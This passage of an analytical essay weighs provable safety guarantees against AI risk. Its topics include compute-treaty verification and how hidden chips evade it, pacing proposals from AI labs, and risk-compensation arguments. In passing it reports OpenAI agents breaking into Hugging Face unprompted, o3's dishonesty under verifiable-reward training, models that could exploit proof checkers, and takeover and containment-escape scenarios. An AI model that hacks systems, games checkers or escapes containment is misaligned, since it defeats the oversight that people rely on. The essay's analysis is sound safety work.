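The other 88 to 95 per cent of GDP comes from work that fails Dalrymple's test. If AI could do all of it, a company selling unrestricted AI would have a market 8 to 20 times as large as a restricted company's. AI can't do all of it, so the real ratio is smaller. But the unrestricted company can also compete for the tasks that pass the test, and its customers don't have to write 50 tie-breakers. The restricted company would mainly keep customers for whom a mistake is very expensive, such as grid operators. Dalrymple says 5 to 12 per cent is a lot, but far less than unrestricted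 AI offers.

On these numbers, profit alone won't persuade developers to accept the restriction. It could still make an agreement easier to accept. In ARIA's model of the race, higher expected earnings under the restriction helped end the deadlock. But each player would still need a way to check that the others were complying.

### How rivals could check a limit on training

Two governments might agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check compliance with such rules without making developers publish their models.

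1. Inspectors register every advanced AI chip when it leaves the factory and keep track of who owns it. This is feasible because only a few factories can make these chips.
2. During training, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model's weights. This is a short string that changes if any weight changes, but from which nobody can recover the weights.
3. The developer stores the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model, and gives inspectors fingerprints of these too. It can't rewrite the record later without the fingerprints failing to match.
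4. Inspectors choose stretches of the training run at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats them and confirms that each version of the model leads to the next.
5. Inspectors add up the declared computing and compare it with what the registered chips could have done in that time.

Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a developer faked 1 per cent of the stretches, 300 random checks would catch at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

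The trusted computer is the hardest part politically, because the developer's secrets have to go into it. A zero-knowledge proof that the developer carried out the chosen stretch correctly could replace that computer. Formal verification could also help with the chips. If engineers prove that the recording software sends out only fingerprints, neither country has to worry that the other is using it to spy.

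Engineers had built some of the parts by 2026. In 2024 cryptographers demonstrated Kaizen, which produces zero-knowledge proofs of training. It needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times as large and takes many thousands of steps to train, so the method is far from practical for frontier models. Nvidia's recent AI chips can sign reports about the software they are running, and the company has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long its messages take to arrive.

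Those signatures can be trusted only if the hardware is secure. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they tapped the memory of up-to-date Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted secret signing keys, which also let them fake the reports used to verify Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals, but a party suspected of violating a treaty would have that access because it owns the building.

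No country has the full system. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately.

### What the inspectors would miss

All five steps depend on the register. If a government makes or smuggles chips that aren't on it, the registered chips will still pass inspection. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so about 12,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit in that time. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 18 megawatts, which a large factory might use. Dalrymple points out that a nuclear test leaves detectable signs in the atmosphere or the ground, whereas a country can hide a data centre under a mountain.

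The limit on training can also become too high, as better algorithms allow developers to train an equally dangerous model with less computing. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, or use its registered chips to run thousands of copies of a finished model that do AI research. A rule about training wouldn't cover running those copies unless the negotiators had thought to include it. Even a perfect proof that a company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations wouldn't establish what the resulting model can do.

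### Why Dalrymple gave up on a slowdown

Dalrymple led ARIA's programme until spring 2026. From 2022 to 2025, his work assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI and that governments would then make everyone with enough computing power adopt it. He still thinks developing such a method is technically possible, but he now thinks governments could not make everyone adopt it.

One reason is timing. In 2022 he expected the method to take five to ten years to develop, which some people thought was wildly optimistic. He now says it would already have needed to be ready.

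Dalrymple puts more weight on China. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the United States and its allies can restrict who gets them. Dalrymple cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a huge Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML. He argues that it doesn't matter much whether the project succeeds, because as long as China's leaders have good reason to think it will, they won't accept a deal that freezes their position, and the Americans can't count on a closed supply chain to enforce one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China was probably many years behind with its own chips. If Bessent is right, the register would work for longer, but that wouldn't change what China's leaders believe about the project.

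Dalrymple also thinks that AI companies have become better at giving their systems good values. This makes a slowdown harder to negotiate, because each government comes to fear its own AI less than a rival secretly breaking the agreement. He says some players would now prefer to race even if everyone else were guaranteed to slow down, which puts them back in what ARIA calls the deadlock.

His confidence in the values of AI systems rests largely on his own long conversations with them. He calls this evidence "radically empirical" and says he can't transfer it to anyone else. However, his argument about negotiations depends only on governments and companies thinking the danger is low, whether or not they are right. He accepts that a serious warning could change their minds, unless it was a case of a person misusing AI.

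He still thinks the United States and China could agree to stop releasing the weights of their most capable models and to offer the models only behind filters that block dangerous requests. He thinks both might sign because the agreement would let them keep racing.

### The calls to slow down

Dalrymple gave that interview before September 2026, and much of what AI companies have said since contradicts his description of players who see the risk as low. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan for pacing AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

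Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that they went further on 30 November. Amodei suggested a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators based in each company. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

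Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for a law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, and Amodei said the delay could last longer. Smaller research projects continue. The delay came days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, so it had new investors to answer to. Dalrymple's account of the incentives doesn't predict that a company in a race would do this. But he puts America's lead over China at several months, and a six-week delay uses up only part of that.

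Governments have done much less. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can afford the fixed costs and small ones can't. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) name competition, profit and President Trump's resistance as the main obstacles.

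From the other side, thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while promoting good practice, and that even its best practice is woefully inadequate.

The November proposals rely more on auditors and evaluators than on proofs. That is probably sensible for the 60-to-90-day wait. Enforcing the wait requires knowing whether staff are using the new model to design its successor or for ordinary work such as fixing payroll software, and a chip performs the same kind of arithmetic for both. OpenAI's limit would be even harder to specify formally, because there is no agreed measure of how much smarter than people an AI is.

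### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent expected it to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

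Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with the competition over AI, which would continue. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted foreign access to advanced chips over the internet, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi asked for joint work to keep AI under human control.

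So far this fits Dalrymple's forecast quite well. The two governments have made narrow agreements that leave both free to race. The reported terms don't limit training, and they don't include the deal he thought most feasible, a halt to releasing the weights of the most capable models. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The American companies are better evidence against his view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without any malicious user, which was close to the kind of warning he had in mind. Company leaders now ask for limits that they would have to obey themselves. Whether that leads to a slowdown depends on Congress and a president who has so far refused.

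### How much time does hardening buy?

A country can harden its power grid without anyone's agreement, and attackers will then need a more capable AI to bring it down, whatever agreements their own governments have signed. If that AI arrives two years after one that could have broken the old grid, the country has gained two years. The same work would gain only one year if AI began to automate its own development and progress doubled in speed, but it would gain four if progress slowed to half the speed. A slowdown would therefore make hardening more valuable, and Anthropic is combining the two on a small scale. During its delay, it has moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to security and other safety work. It reports fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and it trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

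Yudkowsky would say that this only postpones the deadline. In his example of how an AI might kill everyone, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. A guarded synthesiser might stop that attack, but he offers the example as a minimum of what a superhuman AI could think of, and expects a real one to find something better. Meanwhile, the number of developers who could build such an AI keeps growing.

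Dalrymple now hopes the extra time will lead to a coalition of well-behaved AI systems strong enough to contain the hostile ones. He expects these systems to be the main users of the proof tools that ARIA is funding, because they will need to prove things to one another before they can cooperate. If 20 of them work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against people on a given day, he says, a majority will never do so at once.

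That is true if they fail independently. If all 20 share a flaw that has the same daily probability of being triggered, the chance that they turn together within a year is about 31 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31). Dalrymple would reduce this danger by giving the systems different instructions and, ideally, different weights. A proof could confirm that the weights differ, but not that the systems would judge a situation differently. Yudkowsky, who also imagines 20 superintelligences, expects them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

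## How far could total risk fall, and could it rise?

Narrow guarantees can do some good even if governments never agree to a slowdown and AI systems never form a friendly coalition. How much good depends on several things at once, and multiplying them gives a rough estimate. For each pathway, the fall in risk is:

r × c × e × a × (1 − d)

Here r is the risk the pathway contributes, and c is the share of that risk that passes through a component engineers could guard. The chance that the guarantee holds in practice, e, accounts for wrong specifications and a faulty trusted base. Adoption, a, is the share of those components whose owners install the guarantee. Displacement, d, is the share of blocked attacks that succeed anyway by an unguarded route. The total fall in risk is the sum of the results for all pathways.

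The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the true values. Suppose the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe is 10%, and half of that risk comes from human decisions that no guarded machine could block.

| Pathway | r | c | e | a | d | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
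| Human decisions | 5 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

Total risk falls by about 0.86 points, from 10 to 9.14. If every owner installed the guarantees and no attacker found another way to attack, it would fall by 2.52 points, to 7.48. About three quarters of the risk would remain, mainly because much of it doesn't involve a guarded component.

Better proofs would add little. Raising e from 0.9 to 1 in both rows would remove about 0.1 points of risk, whereas halving displacement would remove about 0.3. The zero for human decisions is slightly too low, since an interlock can protect a generator from an operator whom an AI has persuaded. If c were 0.1 there, with the other values from the cyber row, the guarantees would remove another 0.09 points.

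People who disagree about where the danger lies will get different estimates of how far the same guards would reduce risk. Someone who puts 6 points on pandemics and 2 on human decisions gets a fall of about 1.5 points. The formula also assumes that owners install guarantees at random. If the largest power companies install them first, 40 per cent adoption could cover much more than 40 per cent of the danger.

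### One shared step or one route of many

Suppose an attacker can choose among five routes, with chances of success of 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 per cent, and takes the best one. Engineers guard that route and reduce its chance of success to 2 per cent. The attacker then switches to the 18 per cent route, so the total risk falls by only a tenth. In the model's terms, d is 0.89, because switching restores 16 of the 18 percentage points that the guard removed.

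If all five routes pass through the same step, and a guard there stops nine attempts in ten, the best route's chance of success falls to 2 per cent. The others fall in proportion, so switching routes doesn't help the attacker. DNA synthesis is closer to a shared step than a login page at one power company is, though an attacker with access to pathogen samples in a laboratory freezer can skip it.

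Partial adoption has a similar problem when attackers look for the weakest target. If a share a of targets is guarded, an attacker who examines k targets at random finds at least one unguarded with probability 1 − aᵏ. At 90 per cent adoption, that probability is 10 per cent for an attacker who examines one target and 99.5 per cent for an attacker who examines 50, so adoption at that level does almost nothing to stop the second attacker. Raising adoption to 99 per cent lowers the second attacker's chance to about 40 per cent.

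An attacker needs to find only one unguarded DNA supplier. If 70 per cent of suppliers are guarded, as in the example, trying five gives an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one that isn't (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83), though the attacker risks setting off an alarm at each guarded supplier they try. The pandemic row is too optimistic if attackers search this way.

Partial adoption does more to prevent attacks that need many successes at once, such as a continent-wide blackout, than attacks that need only one, such as the theft of a pathogen or a model's weights. If a catastrophe requires blacking out at least 30 of a continent's 50 grid operators, securing any 21 of them prevents it.

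Adoption can also be partial because a government regulates some companies and not others. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses as players in a game. In this model, a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialists can make the AI less safe, while suitable standards for both improve safety and performance compared with no regulation. The result is theoretical, but it's a reason to be wary of requiring proofs from a utility and nothing from the developer whose AI it uses.

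### Do blocked attackers go elsewhere?

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews over 100 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, it found displacement in 26 per cent of 572 comparisons. It found the opposite in 27 per cent, with crime also falling where nobody had added protection. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which reviews 43 studies of larger areas, also finds displacement uncommon.

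The 26 per cent counts how often any displacement appeared, not how much crime moved, so it is not an estimate of d. In 13 studies that allowed the comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. Many offenders stop when an easy opportunity disappears. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell and researchers found no shift to bank robbery.

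This is encouraging about casual misuse of AI, but less so about an attacker determined to cause a catastrophe. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that highly motivated offenders are more likely to switch, and that offenders prefer methods and places they already know. An AI that can quickly teach an unfamiliar method makes that preference less of an obstacle to switching. Researchers may also miss displacement when offenders move to crimes that nobody reports.

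Software is a closer comparison. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts the "zero-days" that Google's security researchers tracked in 2025, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of them, well below their share in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that efforts to harden browsers worked. But the total was 90, within the previous four years' range of 60 to 100, and the share in business technology reached a record 48 per cent.

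Attackers also got around browser sandboxes, which are meant to keep malicious web pages away from the rest of the computer. The sandbox escapes from 2025 that Charrier and colleagues examined all exploited the operating system or the device's hardware components, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox. And 21 of the 43 zero-days in business technology were in security and networking products, which companies often buy for protection. Many of these products had basic flaws, such as failing to check inputs, that a proof could rule out, but attackers would target a verified firewall just as much.

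Attackers may have lost something even though the total held steady. Some attacks on phones now chain three or more flaws together, which raises the count even though each attack has become harder. Attackers have also got better at hiding, so part of the apparent fall in browser attacks may be attacks that nobody detected. Still, skilled attackers clearly do move to other targets, and the invented value of 0.5 for cyber displacement could be too low for the most determined of them.

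### Dalrymple's five dangers

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he puts the chance of doom at less than 5 per cent, down from the seventies in 2022. He divides what remains into five dangers of about one point each:

- He could be wrong that capable AI systems tend to become wise.
- Solar farms could compete with farms for land until people no longer have enough food or space.
- Someone could use AI to make a pathogen bad enough to kill everyone.
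- A country could launch a military strike with AI, without knowing how strong the other side is.
- Two powerful but violent coalitions could go to war.

Of the five, only the pathogen has an obvious machine to guard. With the values from the pandemic row, guards would remove about 0.23 of his 5 points (1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6), or 0.54 with full adoption and no displacement.

Dalrymple also suggests blocking a pandemic at a different step. An airborne pathogen has to travel through air to reach people's lungs, whether its maker ordered DNA or stole a sample, so masks and buildings that keep out contaminated air protect against both. He imagines automated factories around the world producing such equipment, with a proof that they make only masks and not, for example, drones. Most of the protection would come from the masks, and the proof would matter mainly by making people more willing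 to let a very capable AI run the factories.

Narrow guarantees might help a little with his other dangers. If AI systems don't become wise, containers could matter a great deal, and he thinks engineers could build ones that a superintelligence couldn't escape for another 20 or 30 years. They would help only where people use them, though. Guarantees could do little about either kind of war beyond stopping forged orders. Markets and lawmakers, rather than guarantees, would have to settle a dispute over farmland.

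His list also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which he considers inevitable for biological humans over the next century but not necessarily bad. Anyone who counts it as a catastrophe has to add to the risk from human decisions, so guarantees remove a smaller share of the total. His estimate has fallen since 2022 by far more than any reduction in the worked example, mainly because he trusts the values of newer AI models.

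### What would cancel the gain?

In the worked example, 9.14 points of risk remain after the guards are added. If people responded to the guarantees in ways that raised this remainder by a little over 9 per cent, total risk would be back at 10. The formula can't produce such an increase, because it assumes that r stays the same whatever anyone builds. But people may react to a guarantee, and their reactions could increase risk in several ways.

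False assurance is one way total risk could rise. Suppose a water company's inspections catch 70 of every 100 attacks, so 30 succeed. The company then adds a verified component that blocks 60 of every 100 before inspectors see them. If the inspectors still catch 70 per cent of the remaining 40, only 12 succeed. But if managers hear "formally verified" and cancel the inspections, all 40 succeed, 10 more than before the company bought the component.

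*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues, by comparing AI with the history of car safety, that improving one component can change how operators behave, so safety has to include the people and institutions around the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that rules for filtering an AI's inputs and outputs can stop matching real risks as its abilities and uses change. A DNA machine that perfectly enforces last year's list would be an example. Companies can reduce this danger by publishing each proof's assumptions, as seL4's developers do, and by keeping older safeguards until tests show that they are redundant. However, companies will be tempted to drop those safeguards sooner, because cancelling inspections saves money.

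### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Even people who understand exactly how much safer they are may choose to take more risk. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), a paper about HIV prevention, traces much of the interest in this "risk compensation" to the economist Sam Peltzman. In 1975 he argued that drivers cancelled out the benefits of American car safety standards by driving more intensively. According to the paper, later research showed that his results were wrong.

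Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave volunteers an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests, even though the helmet offered no protection there. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (2023) cites one study in which men cycled faster with helmets and women didn't, and another in which helmets made no difference to speed. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023) describes an analysis in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimated protection. For cyclists, at least, any extra risk-taking seems too small to cancel the benefit.

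AI developers may respond more strongly than cyclists, because they can gain a lot by moving faster. Suppose a company accepts a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, and each new model carries a 2 per cent chance, so it releases one model a year. If a guarantee halves the risk from each model, the company can release two a year and leave the yearly risk almost unchanged.

GovAI, a British research group, describes a hypothetical, larger-scale version of this in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and everyone learns about it, yet a few years later companies deploy systems that are just as risky as before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models races between states and finds that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can do less good than expected, or even increase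 the danger.

A safety measure could also prolong the AI race by removing the fear that would have made firms stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can race forever only if the risk is low enough. This concern fits Dalrymple's view that governments are less willing to slow down because they trust their own AI more.

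A safety guarantee is more likely to speed up AI development if developers feel protected by it. A gatekeeper protects the company that wants to deploy a stronger AI, so it could easily encourage that company to go faster. A verified valve at a waterworks protects the town, and few developers will consider it when deciding whether to release a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. If real companies behave in the same way, hardening the waterworks will affect their speed less than a rival's next release will. But the experiment used an idealised game, and the executives of an AI company have far more at stake than the participants did.

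### Money, people and better provers

Money spent on proofs can't be spent on other protections. Dalrymple himself recommends more protective equipment and faster vaccine development to anyone worried about catastrophic risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the effort that cut total risk by 0.86 points in the example could instead have halved the 3-point pandemic risk through masks and vaccines. Choosing proofs would then have left total risk 0.64 points higher than choosing masks and vaccines.

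If work on provable guarantees draws people away from work that would reduce risk more, that is a missed opportunity, but risk would still be lower than if nobody had done either. The loss may also be smaller than it looks, since an expert in program verification can't quickly become an expert in vaccines. Diverting people can also help when it takes them from the work that creates the danger, as when Anthropic moved engineers from building capabilities to security.

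Proof tools might directly make AI more dangerous. ARIA said in its November 2025 interview with Dalrymple that it would open-source its toolkit so that leading laboratories could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. Companies want hard new tasks for training, and verifying a firewall is one. A proof checker also gives training feedback that is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. Dalrymple called this a "win-win" because better models would make ARIA's tools more useful.

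A model that learns to reason through a long proof may get better at other long tasks, including planning an attack. Finding a flaw and proving that none exists both require working out everything a program can do. But AI companies already train models on mathematics and code, so ARIA's tools may add only a little to what the models would have learned anyway. If the tools made a dangerous model arrive two months sooner and hardened systems six months sooner, defenders would gain four months, and they would lose four if the figures were reversed. ARIA hasn't published an estimate of either effect.

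Dalrymple has since become more worried about some of this training. In the 2026 interview he urged laboratories not to use "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which software scores a model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. He blames this method for the dishonesty he saw in OpenAI's o3. He makes a partial exception for Lean, whose checker verifies proofs almost completely, but he expects stronger models to exploit the checker or prove a subtly different statement. Lean accepted false proofs this year, so he was right to worry. A laboratory that rewarded a model for getting proofs past a faulty checker could be training it to produce false proofs that pass the check meant to contain it.

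### Security for whoever is in charge

A verified system protects whoever controls it. Verified software could have protected Iran's uranium plant from Stuxnet, and people who thought the plant was part of a weapons programme would have seen that as a loss. A dictator with verified drones would have less to fear from sabotage, and a hostile AI that took over a hardened data centre might be harder to remove.

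Dalrymple expects some powerful people to keep their position for perhaps 10 or 20 years by holding final authority over a million AI "geniuses". Secure hardware would make it harder for anyone else to take that authority. In the worked example, if the risk from human decisions rose by about 17 per cent, it would cancel the 0.86-point reduction in total risk.

Insecure systems also help tyrants, though. Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days in 2025 to spyware companies than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since Google's researchers began tracking zero-days. They say many of these companies' customers use such flaws in attacks that erode civil liberties and human rights. A verified phone would protect a journalist from those customers. Verification is therefore more likely to spread power when it reaches ordinary people's devices than when only armies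 and data centres have it.

Requiring several signatures does little against a ruler who appoints all the signatories. Designers could prove that no action by a hostile AI can disable an emergency shutdown. A proof about software does not stop someone who can get past a data centre's guards from cutting its power cable.

### The climber and the chalk

A more general argument would count against almost any safety measure that lets AI become more powerful. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk. Chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

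1. An AI system will eventually suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful the AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of the AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is wrong. They exclude measures that don't make the danger grow, such as locking a door, which doesn't help to develop more powerful burglars.

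Hardening a power grid doesn't improve the AI, but a container can let a company use an AI it would otherwise have judged too dangerous. The argument that safety measures can raise risk by encouraging the use of more dangerous AI is therefore stronger against trusted tools and gatekeepers than against verified firewalls. However, Cappelen and colleagues add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which could speed up its development. A grid that can survive AI attacks might help make AI seem safe.

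They also doubt that safety can keep up with growing power, because safety measures rely on fallible people and devices, and because each further improvement gets harder as safety nears perfection. A proof partly avoids the second problem by covering every input at once, but it still relies on the people who write its specification and decide where to install it.

The answer depends on whether AI power ever stops growing. Cappelen and colleagues are right about the case where it never does. Suppose a first failure would do 1 unit of damage this year, and growing AI power raises that by 10 per cent a year. If the chance of failure stays at 20 per cent a year forever, the expected damage of the first failure is 1.67 units. Cutting the yearly chance to 10 per cent raises the expected damage to 10 units, because the first failure tends to come later, when AI is far more powerful.

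But if the danger ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers have learned to give AI safe goals, the same cut lowers the expected damage from 1.20 units to 0.96 and raises the chance of getting through the decade without a failure from 11 to 35 per cent. Safety measures that delay failure are therefore valuable only if somebody can use the time to end the danger. A commenter on *AI Safety* made the related objection that the paper overlooks the main measure many safety advocates want, which is to halt development rather than make it safer as it continues.

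Counting only the first failure can also lead to bad decisions. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village means the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but it still saves 2,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that losing the village might have prompted the town to protect itself.

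Something like that may have happened with AI this year, when the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. A verified barrier could have prevented the break-in, but it might also have removed one reason they changed their minds. Nobody knows how much the break-in influenced them. Operators can keep some of the benefit of a warning by having each barrier record what it blocks and by publishing serious attempts, although governments can more easily ignore a report of a failed attack.
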